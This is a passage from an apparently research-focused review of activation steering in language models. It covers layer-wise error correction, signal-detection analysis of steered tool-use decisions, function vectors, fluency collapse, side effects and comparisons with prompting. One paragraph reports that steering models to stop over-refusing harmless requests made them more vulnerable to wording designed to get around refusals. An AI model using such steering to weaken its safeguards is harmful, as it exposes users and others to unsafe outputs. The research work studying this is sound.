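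They also tracked an added vector through the network and found that its effect along the original direction shrank roughly exponentially. They argue that late pushes fail both because the network removes them and because the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. The second explanation is more convincing, since a late push has fewer layers left to remove it. They also tried the same vector lengths at every layer, so the relative amplitude was smaller at later layers, which could account for some of the failures.

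Other findings fall outside the account:

- Flips at the last layer follow from the straight-line margin alone.
- Random directions should disturb the output less than meaningful ones, but in GPT-2-XL a random vector moved the next-token probabilities more than an anger vector of the same length.
- The plateau experiments change one token once, so they may overstate how much steering a model can absorb over a whole reply.

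### Is it error correction?

These experiments show that later layers shrink many small disturbances and treat natural activations differently from artificial ones. Calling this error correction is a stronger claim, because it means that the network removes accidental noise while preserving the features it needs.

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory that Heimersheim and Mendel were testing, objected that their results would follow from two simpler facts. First, a model that works well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so real activations should have plateaus around them. Second, if the model reads information along particular directions, pushes in those directions should matter more. Neither fact requires superposition. Heimersheim accepted that the experiment can't establish superposition, but replied that the objection doesn't explain how the model becomes insensitive to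 small pushes. In a test at the 12th layer instead of the second, pushes towards real activations and towards random points no longer had different effects, which suggests that the layers in between cause the difference.

The exponent p is a more specific test. If p were 2, the model could favour at most as many independent directions as its activations have dimensions, which is too few for superposition. An exponent above 2 removes that limit but doesn't explain why the model responds differently to different directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say plateaus could instead reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return activations to the region that natural text occupies. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features.

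Finlayson and colleagues call their work largely exploratory. Their artificial activations match the mean and covariance of natural ones but lack finer structure, so the network may be responding to unfamiliar input in general. A more direct test would be to block the opposing updates and see whether the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Patrawala and colleagues propose a related experiment, training models whose design reduces the opposition between layers. If those models predicted text better, the opposition would look more like a side effect of the architecture than a useful correction.

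## When a choice flips, what has changed: the model's reading of the case or only its answer?

Suppose a model inspects photographs of damaged buildings, and steering makes it label more of the buildings unsafe. The added vector may have changed how the model represents the damage, or it may have made the model more likely to answer "unsafe" regardless of what the photographs show. Both changes can produce the same answers, so distinguishing them requires further tests.

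### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, treats a yes-or-no decision as a comparison between evidence and a threshold. The evidence varies from case to case, but is stronger on average where "yes" is correct. The observer says yes whenever it exceeds the threshold. A correct yes is a hit, and an incorrect one is a false alarm. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F give two measures:

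d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for the two kinds of case. When d′ is zero, the observer can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means the observer is reluctant to say yes. Both formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of case.

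Suppose a model sees 100 requests that need a tool and 100 that don't. Three different interventions each raise its hits from 50 to 77:

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50 | 7 | 71.5% | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Lower threshold | 77 | 23 | 77.0% | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Better discrimination | 77 | 7 | 85.0% | 2.21 | 0.37 |
| Worse discrimination | 77 | 50 | 63.5% | 0.74 | −0.37 |

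Lowering the threshold improves accuracy here because the model's threshold started too high. If it had started at c = 0, the same shift would have reduced accuracy.

It is tempting to conclude that only the answer changed when c moves and d′ doesn't, but this goes too far. Suppose a model says yes when w · h > t, where w is the direction it reads as evidence and t is its threshold. After steering, the condition is w · (h + αv) > t, which is the same as

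w · h > t − α(w · v)

Adding the same amount of evidence to every case produces exactly the same answers as lowering the decision threshold. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* makes this point about human observers, in whom the two can't be told apart from behaviour without a direct measure of their internal state. Most steering methods add the same vector to every case, so d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes between cases, could stay constant even if the vector changed the evidence.

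Researchers can measure a language model's internal state directly with linear probes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probe results with the answers of six base models and their further-trained versions. The probes classified negated statements as true or false with near-perfect accuracy in every model, yet several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Probes are less useful for checking a steered activation, because adding the steering vector v changes the score of any probe that points partly along v, whether or not the model uses that direction.

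### Steering the decision to act

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, steered 16 open models on When2Call, a benchmark in which the model should sometimes call a tool and sometimes hold back. They trained a linear probe to predict each model's own yes-or-no answers about whether using a tool was wise. They then added the probe's direction 60% of the way through the network. From the strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its unsteered value, they chose the one with the lowest c. These are the five models they studied most closely:

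| Model | Calls, unsteered | Calls, steered | c, unsteered | c, steered | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% | 55% | 0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

Eleven of the 16 models moved significantly towards acting, but only Command-R, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B passed all the further checks. In these four, the shift grew steadily with steering strength and was at least three times as large as the shift from any of three control directions of the same length. At least half of the shift remained after Dong and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that lay along the directions for refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

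No steering strength kept d′, the measure of how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, within the permitted range in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The same was true of Mistral-Small-24B on two of four other benchmarks, one about whether a question needs a tool and one about the order of steps in a recipe. In these cases, the researchers couldn't move the criterion without also changing d′.

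d′ stays stable on When2Call partly because the selection rule discards every steering strength that changes d′ much. A test on the researchers' own questions is more informative, because they chose the direction and strength on one half of the questions and measured the effect on the other. Steering lowered c from 0.75 to 0.42 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.57 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-27B, while d′ changed by −0.02 and +0.03.

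A shift in c can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant choosing to use it. Of the 16 models tested, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" to both versions, so their apparent reluctance to act was mainly a preference for that word. The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers allowed for any such preference.

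To see what steering had shifted, the researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered answers. After training, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often under the normal wording but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings, so most of the shift was towards the word "Yes". For comparison, they trained two models to imitate copies whose "Yes" logits they had raised. On two benchmarks where "Yes" isn't a possible answer, this shifted Qwen3-8B half to three-quarters as much as imitating the steered model did, but it didn't make Gemma 3 12B any readier to act. Steering had therefore also made the models somewhat readier to act in general.

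Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to tune either the steering strength or a constant added to the answer token's logit. The constant, which adjusts only the output, did at least as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Does steering recreate a state the model would reach by itself?

A steering vector might work by putting the model into the state that a prompt calling for the target behaviour would have produced. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* using function vectors. These are steering vectors built from the outputs of a few attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that help a model infer a task from examples.

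Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and then a new word. Shuffling the answers among the examples hid the task, and steering had to restore it. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English into Spanish, with 64 test prompts each.

As a reference, the researchers ran the shuffled prompt but replaced the final token's activation with its activation from the correct prompt, at the steered layer and every later layer. This made both models prefer the right answer on every prompt. The table shows how much each intervention raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative, as a fraction of the effect of this replacement.

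| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Correct-minus-shuffled difference, at the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
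| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" means the distance between a model's activations for the correct and shuffled prompts, which was typically 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, or 77 and 26 times the natural size. Copying the natural activation at that layer and adding the function vector at natural size both did almost nothing, so steering can't have worked by restoring the natural state there.

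In Llama, the other vectors had little positive effect at the same length, so the intended vector's size alone can't explain its effect. In Qwen, a random vector was weaker than the intended one, but a vector for a different task worked just as well, so the effect wasn't specific to the task.

Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering was strong there, so the result may not be typical. They also took the vectors from attention heads in later layers than the ones they steered. Activations for the correct and shuffled prompts may hardly differ at the earlier layer because the model hasn't yet identified the task. If so, the vector could be supplying information early that the model normally computes later. Effective vectors also don't always exceed natural differences between activations, since most tool choices switched before the added vector reached the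 full distance between the two tools' average activations.

### Subtracting the vector and swapping the labels

Shih and colleagues ran two more tests to see what happens to the vector after they add it. In the first, they added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting task state, the effect should have remained after the subtraction.

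In all 14 cases carried forward, subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. This counts against the idea that the model quickly converts the vector into a state that no longer depends on it. But if intervening layers had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave a push in the opposite direction, which could hide such a state even if it had formed.

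The second test asks whether the vector carries an abstract signal for "the correct answer". The researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the assignment while keeping the task the same. Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in label 0's margin over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the change in that same margin when label 1 is correct. They split the effect into two parts:

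S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures how much the effect follows the correct answer, and T measures how much it favours the same label regardless of which answer is correct. A pure push towards the correct answer might give g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so that S = 1 and T = 0. A pure push towards label 0 might give g₀ = g₁ = 1, so that S = 0 and T = 1.

| Model | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.315 | −1.094 |
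| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.250 | 0.225 |

Converted back, the Qwen figures show that steering favoured label 1 by 1.41 when that label was wrong and by 0.78 when it was right. S was also negative in Llama, so neither model's vector acted as a general signal for correctness. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. The test doesn't rule out a narrower signal such as "translate into Spanish", which might not favour the right label.

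### A push on the output, layer by layer

In the tool-calling study, Wu and colleagues compared their steering direction with an "output direction" built from the weights that turn the final residual stream into scores for the tools' names. If steering only raises the score of the target tool's name, the output direction should work just as well at every layer.

At the last layer, it worked at least as well as the steering direction. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the steering direction switched more calls. The researchers chose the layers where this advantage was largest using the same requests they evaluated, but the advantage at those layers held on different requests.

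They then removed the part of the steering vector that lay along any of the 15 tools' output directions and restored the vector's original length. At the best middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained, but at the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched.

The last-layer result is almost just arithmetic, since no later layer can turn the rest of the vector into a higher score. The earlier sweep of coefficients very probably used the last layer, so its sharp flips are best understood as pushes on the output. A vector added in the middle layers must act through the computation that follows.

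It is less certain what steering changes. A program that turned each request into a vector, without access to the model's activations, identified the required tool about as well as the activations did. The tool vectors may therefore partly encode the request's topic. Topic can't be the whole explanation, because steering between tools that all concerned airline bookings still produced the target tool's full name for 52% of pairs on Gemma and 44% on Qwen.

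### A criterion shift that began in perception

*FearCaut-Qwen* directly tests where a shift in criterion arises. Its model assesses earthquake damage in two stages. It first turns photographs of a building into a written report. It then combines the report with similar cases and safety rules to label the building green, yellow or red (unsafe).

The test set has 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. Without steering, the model labelled 10 buildings red, all correctly. When steered with a vector made from frightening and neutral scenes unrelated to building damage, it labelled 38 red, 28 of them unsafe. The criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

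The fall in d′ is fragile because the unsteered model made no false alarms. The z-score of a zero rate is minus infinity, so the calculation adds half a false alarm. If the model had made one false alarm, its d′ would have been 1.03 even without steering, while its criterion would still have been about 1.11. The large criterion shift is much more reliable, although it comes from one model and a small test set.

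These figures might suggest that steering changed only the final decision, but steering each stage separately gave a different picture:

| Stage steered | Additional unsafe buildings labelled red | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 100% |
| Perception only | 17 | 94.4% |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 5.6% |

When the researcher steered only the reasoning stage, the written report and the retrieved cases and rules were identical to those in the unsteered run. When the researcher steered only the perception stage, the report changed, and the unsteered reasoning stage then reached a different decision based on it. The shift in criterion therefore arose mostly in how the model described the building.

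Steering towards fear raised the average severity of damage in the reports, but so did steering away from it, even though that eliminated red labels. Steering also changed unrelated details, such as the stated type of construction, which matched the unsteered report for only 27 of the 65 buildings. It altered the model's account of each building without making it more accurate.

Adjusting the output also worked less well here than in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Lowering the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities until it labelled 38 buildings red gave a d′ of 0.53, about half the value with steering.

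### What a change in the model's reading looks like

Shih and colleagues also gave a clear example of changing the information a model computes from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at this bit's token to encode the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged.

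The model then applied the next move to the edited value. Its next state was the one the edited value implied on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A push towards a fixed answer couldn't produce this pattern, because the correct result depends on a move the edit doesn't specify.

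A function vector produced the desired next state on 64% of items in the first version, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that the successful edit had used, which suggests that it worked differently. A flip shows that a vector can change the choice at a given layer and strength. To show that the vector has also changed the model's reading of the case, an experimenter needs a later step whose result depends on the altered value.

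## Why does strong steering ruin the text, and how much room is left before it does?

Steering harms a model's predictions slowly at first and then quickly. Near zero, the harm grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the harm. At very large coefficients, the added vector is so much larger than everything else in the residual stream that the next word no longer depends on the prompt.

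### Small pushes cost little

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity. For their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a small push raises cross-entropy by about

ΔCE ≈ ½ · V · α²

V is the variance of the log-odds M(z) over possible next tokens, averaged over contexts in proportion to how often they occur. V is large when the vector favours some likely tokens much more than others.

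The formula has no term in α itself. Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the total to 1, so the exact increase in one context is

ΔCE = log(average of e^(αM)) − α · (average of M)

where both averages use the unsteered probabilities. For small α, the first term is approximately α times the average of M, plus ½α² times the variance. The parts proportional to α cancel. They have to, because the model has learned the true probabilities exactly and no other probabilities give a lower cross-entropy. At a minimum the slope is zero.

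In the earlier example with "sad", "happy" and "ecstatic", V is 0.79 in the gloomy context. The table compares the exact loss of fluency with the approximation.

| α | Increase in cross-entropy | ½ · V · α² | Perplexity multiplied by | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 13.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 1.02 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.099 | 1.16 | 33.1% |
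| 1 | 0.804 | 0.397 | 2.2 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 3.54 | 1.59 | 34 | 98.5% |

Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in joy words but more than quadruples the loss of fluency. At small α, the gain is proportional to α and the loss to α², so weak steering adds the most joy words relative to the fluency lost.

The intended change also raises cross-entropy, even when it doesn't harm fluency. At a coefficient of 1, the steered probabilities are exactly those of a joyful context, so text generated from them would be perfectly fluent. Perplexity more than doubles only because it is measured on test text that is still gloomy.

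Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance applies to the average over data that the model has fitted perfectly. On other text, the slope of performance at zero steering strength can be nonzero, so steering can help. For instance, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered perplexity on text about weddings.

On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy in the eleven real models did follow a U shape around zero steering strength. Further from zero it levelled off, whereas in the simplified model it would keep rising, because that model lacks normalisation.

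### Very large pushes erase the prompt

The model normalises the final stream, h + αv + R(α), before it computes the logits. As α grows, h stays fixed and αv grows in proportion. The later layers' updates, R(α), stay bounded, because each layer normalises its input first. The stream therefore points more and more nearly along v, and normalisation discards its length. If the experimenter steers every position, the logits approach

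LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. Nothing in this expression depends on the prompt. For large negative coefficients, −v takes the place of v.

Suppose v has length 10 and the rest of the final stream has length 400. A coefficient of 4 adds a vector of length 40, a tenth the length of the rest. A coefficient of 200 adds a vector of length 2,000, and if it is perpendicular to the rest, the stream then points about 11° away from v.

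At that coefficient, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most probable next tokens when they steered towards joy, and "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" when they steered towards mathematics. Some lists fit their concept less well, with "truth" and "thieves" appearing for lying and "religious" for optimism. Steering at middle and late layers produced words closer to the concept than steering at early layers.

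In the limit of strong steering, the model assigns the same next-word probabilities at every step, whatever it has already written. Greedy decoding would repeat one word forever, and sampling would produce concept words in no particular order. The fixed probabilities also explain why cross-entropy levels off.

### Invented facts, then loops

Text usually breaks down well before that limit. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models summarize dialogues, news articles and scientific papers while steering them for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic. They tested coefficients from −5 to 5, and quality fell substantially in every model when the coefficient went beyond 2 in either direction.

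The summaries got worse in two stages as the steering grew stronger. At first they contained invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that weren't in the source when the researchers steered towards positive sentiment. With stronger steering, they turned into loops of words associated with the vector. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, probably because a summary needs happy events to be cheerful but can be made simpler just by changing the words.

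*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar loops. When steered towards carrots, SmolLM3-3B wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. That sentence is grammatical, and most of its words have nothing to do with carrots, so the vector didn't yet determine every word. A plausible explanation is that steering keeps making "carrot" likely, and the model's ordinary tendency to continue a repeated pattern keeps the loop going.

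Perplexity can miss such loops. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between the output's perplexity and its fluency as scored by a judge model. Some good writing also had high perplexity because its wording was unusual.

The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Ten copies of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words among 100, a ratio of 0.06. It works well here because most failures were loops, but it would be less useful for detecting varied text that makes no sense.

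This weakness affects only one of the two ways researchers use perplexity. Macocco and colleagues had a separate, unsteered model score the steered text, and text stuck in a loop can score well on that test. In the web-text experiment, the steered model itself had to predict ordinary text, and a model that kept predicting carrots would do badly.

### Fluency, capability and related behaviour

Besides harming fluency and capability, steering can change a neighbouring behaviour that the experimenter wanted to leave alone.

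In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used five methods to make four instruction-tuned models, with up to 8 billion parameters, stop refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous. In 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model, accuracy on MMLU changed by 8 percentage points or less. The exception was a vector trained directly on example answers, which lowered Qwen-7B's accuracy by 29 points and made its text much less fluent. The models also mostly kept refusing plainly harmful requests.

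But when such requests included wording designed to get around a refusal, steering made the models less safe in all 20 combinations, even though the researchers had included examples of proper refusals when they built the vectors. Testing only fluency and exam questions would not have revealed this.

Benchmarks can also fail to show a loss of capability if the model already scored poorly on them. Goyal and Daumé report that steering did not change Gemma-2B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but that score was zero before steering.

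The side effects of steering can be asymmetric. Braun and colleagues found that steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, while steering sentiment barely changed toxicity.

The angle between two steering vectors weakly predicts which way steering one behaviour will move the other, and barely predicts how far. In the experiment in which Raj held relative amplitude at 0.20, the cosine similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes.

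### Does the damage come from amplitude or direction?

In the theorem, the harm from steering grows with α², at a rate set by V. A vector that changed no token's logit relative to any other would have a V of zero and do no harm at any length.

The best way to separate the two is to compare different vectors of equal length. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They compared four ways of making a vector, including a difference of means and their own method, which combines sparse-autoencoder features. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and added it at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the coefficient was also the amplitude.

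With all four methods, perplexity on ordinary web text began to rise more steeply at an amplitude of about 40. This shared threshold suggests that amplitude matters more than the method used to make the vector. Direction still had some influence, since vectors taken straight from a sparse autoencoder raised perplexity at lower amplitudes than the others. Scores on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, stayed close to normal at amplitudes below 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150.

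At the highest amplitudes, the benchmark scores approached zero. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers, which is a failure of fluency more than a loss of knowledge.

Raj's results also suggest that damage increases with relative amplitude. Across 56 steering conditions, covering seven behaviours in four models, relative amplitude had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in cross-entropy on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. Raj also tested random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, but measured only their effect on the target behaviour, so the results don't show how much of the damage any vector of that length would cause.

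How strongly a model can be steered before its text degrades seems to depend on the vector's direction. In summaries written by Llama 8B, quality fell markedly at coefficients above 1 with the toxicity vector but stayed stable up to 1.5 with the sentiment vector. However, Braun and colleagues left the vectors at their original lengths, so the difference may have arisen because the toxicity vector was longer.

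Reversing a vector is a cleaner test because its length stays the same. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some weak pushes slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score, but the gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the vectors. This counts against an explanation that Soo and colleagues suggested for a similar rise on MMLU-Pro, that a small push might act as helpful noise, because noise should help about equally in either direction. A term proportional to α would produce an effect that changes sign with the coefficient, and the theorem rules out such a term only for text that the model already predicts perfectly.

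### How much room is there?

One defense of steering is that collapse at high coefficients doesn't matter because nobody has to push that hard. On this view, losses are small within the usable range, which runs from the flip point to the collapse point, where the output stops being coherent. The flat stretch that Soo and colleagues found below an amplitude of 50 supports this view.

Raj put the claim to a stricter test in November 2026, using Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of seven behaviours, Raj steered both towards and away from the trait, which gives 56 cases. The procedure for each case was:

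1. Choose the layer that gives the largest behavioural effect.
2. Try coefficients up to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
3. Keep only coefficients for which the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays within a fixed loss budget on all three.
4. Of these, take the coefficient with the largest behavioural effect, or leave the model unsteered if none qualifies.
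5. Fix the setting and test it on new questions, for both behaviour and accuracy.

| Loss budget | Cases with a usable coefficient | Passed both tests on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the 1-point budget, the behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but benchmark accuracy held up in only 9.

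Few settings pass the 1-point limit partly because the benchmarks are small. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 8% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy would be more than 1 percentage point below zero, so the setting would fail. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than 1 point, and Raj makes the same reservation.

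At the chosen settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by a moderate 12 percentage points on average.

The settings chosen under the 3-point budget did more harm on tests that weren't used to choose them. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 percentage points. The GSM8K figure is imprecise, since Raj used only 64 problems and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Still, a larger loss on GSM8K makes sense, because a worked solution has many more steered tokens than a multiple-choice answer.

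Raj also tested steering on long answers, comparing responses to the same prompt with steering in each direction and without steering. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of responses from scoring, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one response in each still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. In the remaining sets, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4, which looks more like general damage to the text than control over hallucination.

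The reply therefore holds for the benchmarks that define the range, but not necessarily for other tasks. Some traits may have no usable range. In Llama 8B's summaries, toxicity appeared only at coefficients of 2 and above, by which point quality had already dropped. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which steering has to overcome before it has any visible effect.

The range can also shrink when the prompts change. Yang and colleagues chose coefficients for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts and then used them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. With difference-of-means vectors, the concept score rose by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. Fluency, scored on the same scale, fell by 0.26 in English and by 0.58 in the other languages.

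### Steering compared with prompting

An alternative to steering is to prompt the model for the behaviour. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several sparse-autoencoder features. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, and had the models write out their reasoning. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

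| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neither | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Neither | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
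| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it also made the responses much worse. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the strength that Goodfire recommends, and weaker steering might have been a better compromise. They also counted a response as wrong if its answer wasn't properly marked, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to formatting errors.

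The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the request. On the 8B model, accuracy was 61.4% when Auto Steer made the answers persuasive and 24.7% when it made them educational. Auto Steer sets the feature values separately for each request, so the two cases may differ in amplitude as well as direction.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem of testing at a single strength by running most steering methods at a range of coefficients. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models, and combined eleven measures of side effects into one score. No activation steering method produced stronger expression of the target concept than prompting without also causing greater side effects. This held for more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures.

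Some steering methods can make a concept more prominent than prompting does, so prompting isn't better for every purpose. On English prompts with the 2B model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 out of 2 and lowered the answers' relevance to the instruction by 0.11. A method that learns how strongly to push each token raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. The simple difference of means did worse than prompting on both measures, raising the concept score by 0.31 and lowering relevance by 0.27.

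These experiments mostly test whether a method can add something to the text, but Macocco and colleagues also tested removal. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3. In the base models, prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at making the model write about 60 concepts such as carrots, and they produced more fluent text. But all three steering methods were better than prompting and fine-tuning at reducing toxic language. The test prompts were written to provoke toxic replies, so they can counteract a polite instruction, but an experimenter can add a vector whatever the prompt contains.

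On the instruction-tuned models, steering hardly introduced the concepts at all. The text stayed fluent, but only because the push had done so little.

Prompting and steering can also work together. In Gemma 12B, Braun and colleagues needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift the sentiment of summaries by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. With a matching instruction in the prompt, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough. If the damage from steering grows with α², a third of the coefficient does about a ninth of the damage. The benefit comes entirely from the smaller coefficient, because at the same coefficient the combination damaged the text more than steering alone.

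## Do smaller models need stronger pushes?

The clearest evidence that smaller models need stronger pushes comes from the tool-calling sweep by Wu and colleagues. In that sweep, a coefficient of 1 equals the full distance between two tools' average states. The table shows the share of tool pairs for which the model switched tools. All the models are instruction-tuned.

| Model | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 2.0 | α = 3.0 |
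|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 30% | 45% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 5% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight models, 4B to 27B | 0% | 0–50% | 85–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B reached 90% and 85% only at a coefficient of 1.0, while all eight larger models had reached at least 85% by 0.7. By linear interpolation, these two small models cross 50% at about 0.70 and 0.74. The larger models cross at 0.56 on average, so the small ones needed a coefficient between a quarter and a third larger. Qwen 3 1.7B crosses at 0.59, within the larger models' range, so the evidence for a size effect here comes from only two models with 20 pairs each.

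The small models' curves are shifted to the right and are also shallower. At a push of 0.5, 6 of Gemma 3 1B's 20 pairs had switched, while none of Gemma 3 4B's had. This could not happen if the 1B model's flip points were just the 4B model's raised by a third. The 1B model's flip points are more spread out, with some pairs switching easily and others requiring an unusually large push.

Gemma 3 270M stayed at the 20% chance rate throughout, but this isn't evidence that it needs a stronger push, because it wasn't matching tools to requests even without steering. In a separate test with 15 tools, it named the right tool for one request in 15 without steering, and it named the target for 14 of 210 pairs both with and without steering. A model that names the same tool every time would get exactly these scores.

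The other small models are also worse at the task. Without steering, Gemma 3 1B named the right tool for 8 of the 15 requests and Qwen 3 0.6B for 10, compared with 12 to 15 for the larger models. This doesn't seem to explain their poor response to steering, because they did little better on the pairs where the unsteered model got the request right. At α = 0.7, Gemma 3 1B switched 32% of those pairs and 31% of all pairs, while Qwen 3 0.6B switched 48% and 45%. The larger models switched 58% to 78% of the pairs where they were right without steering.

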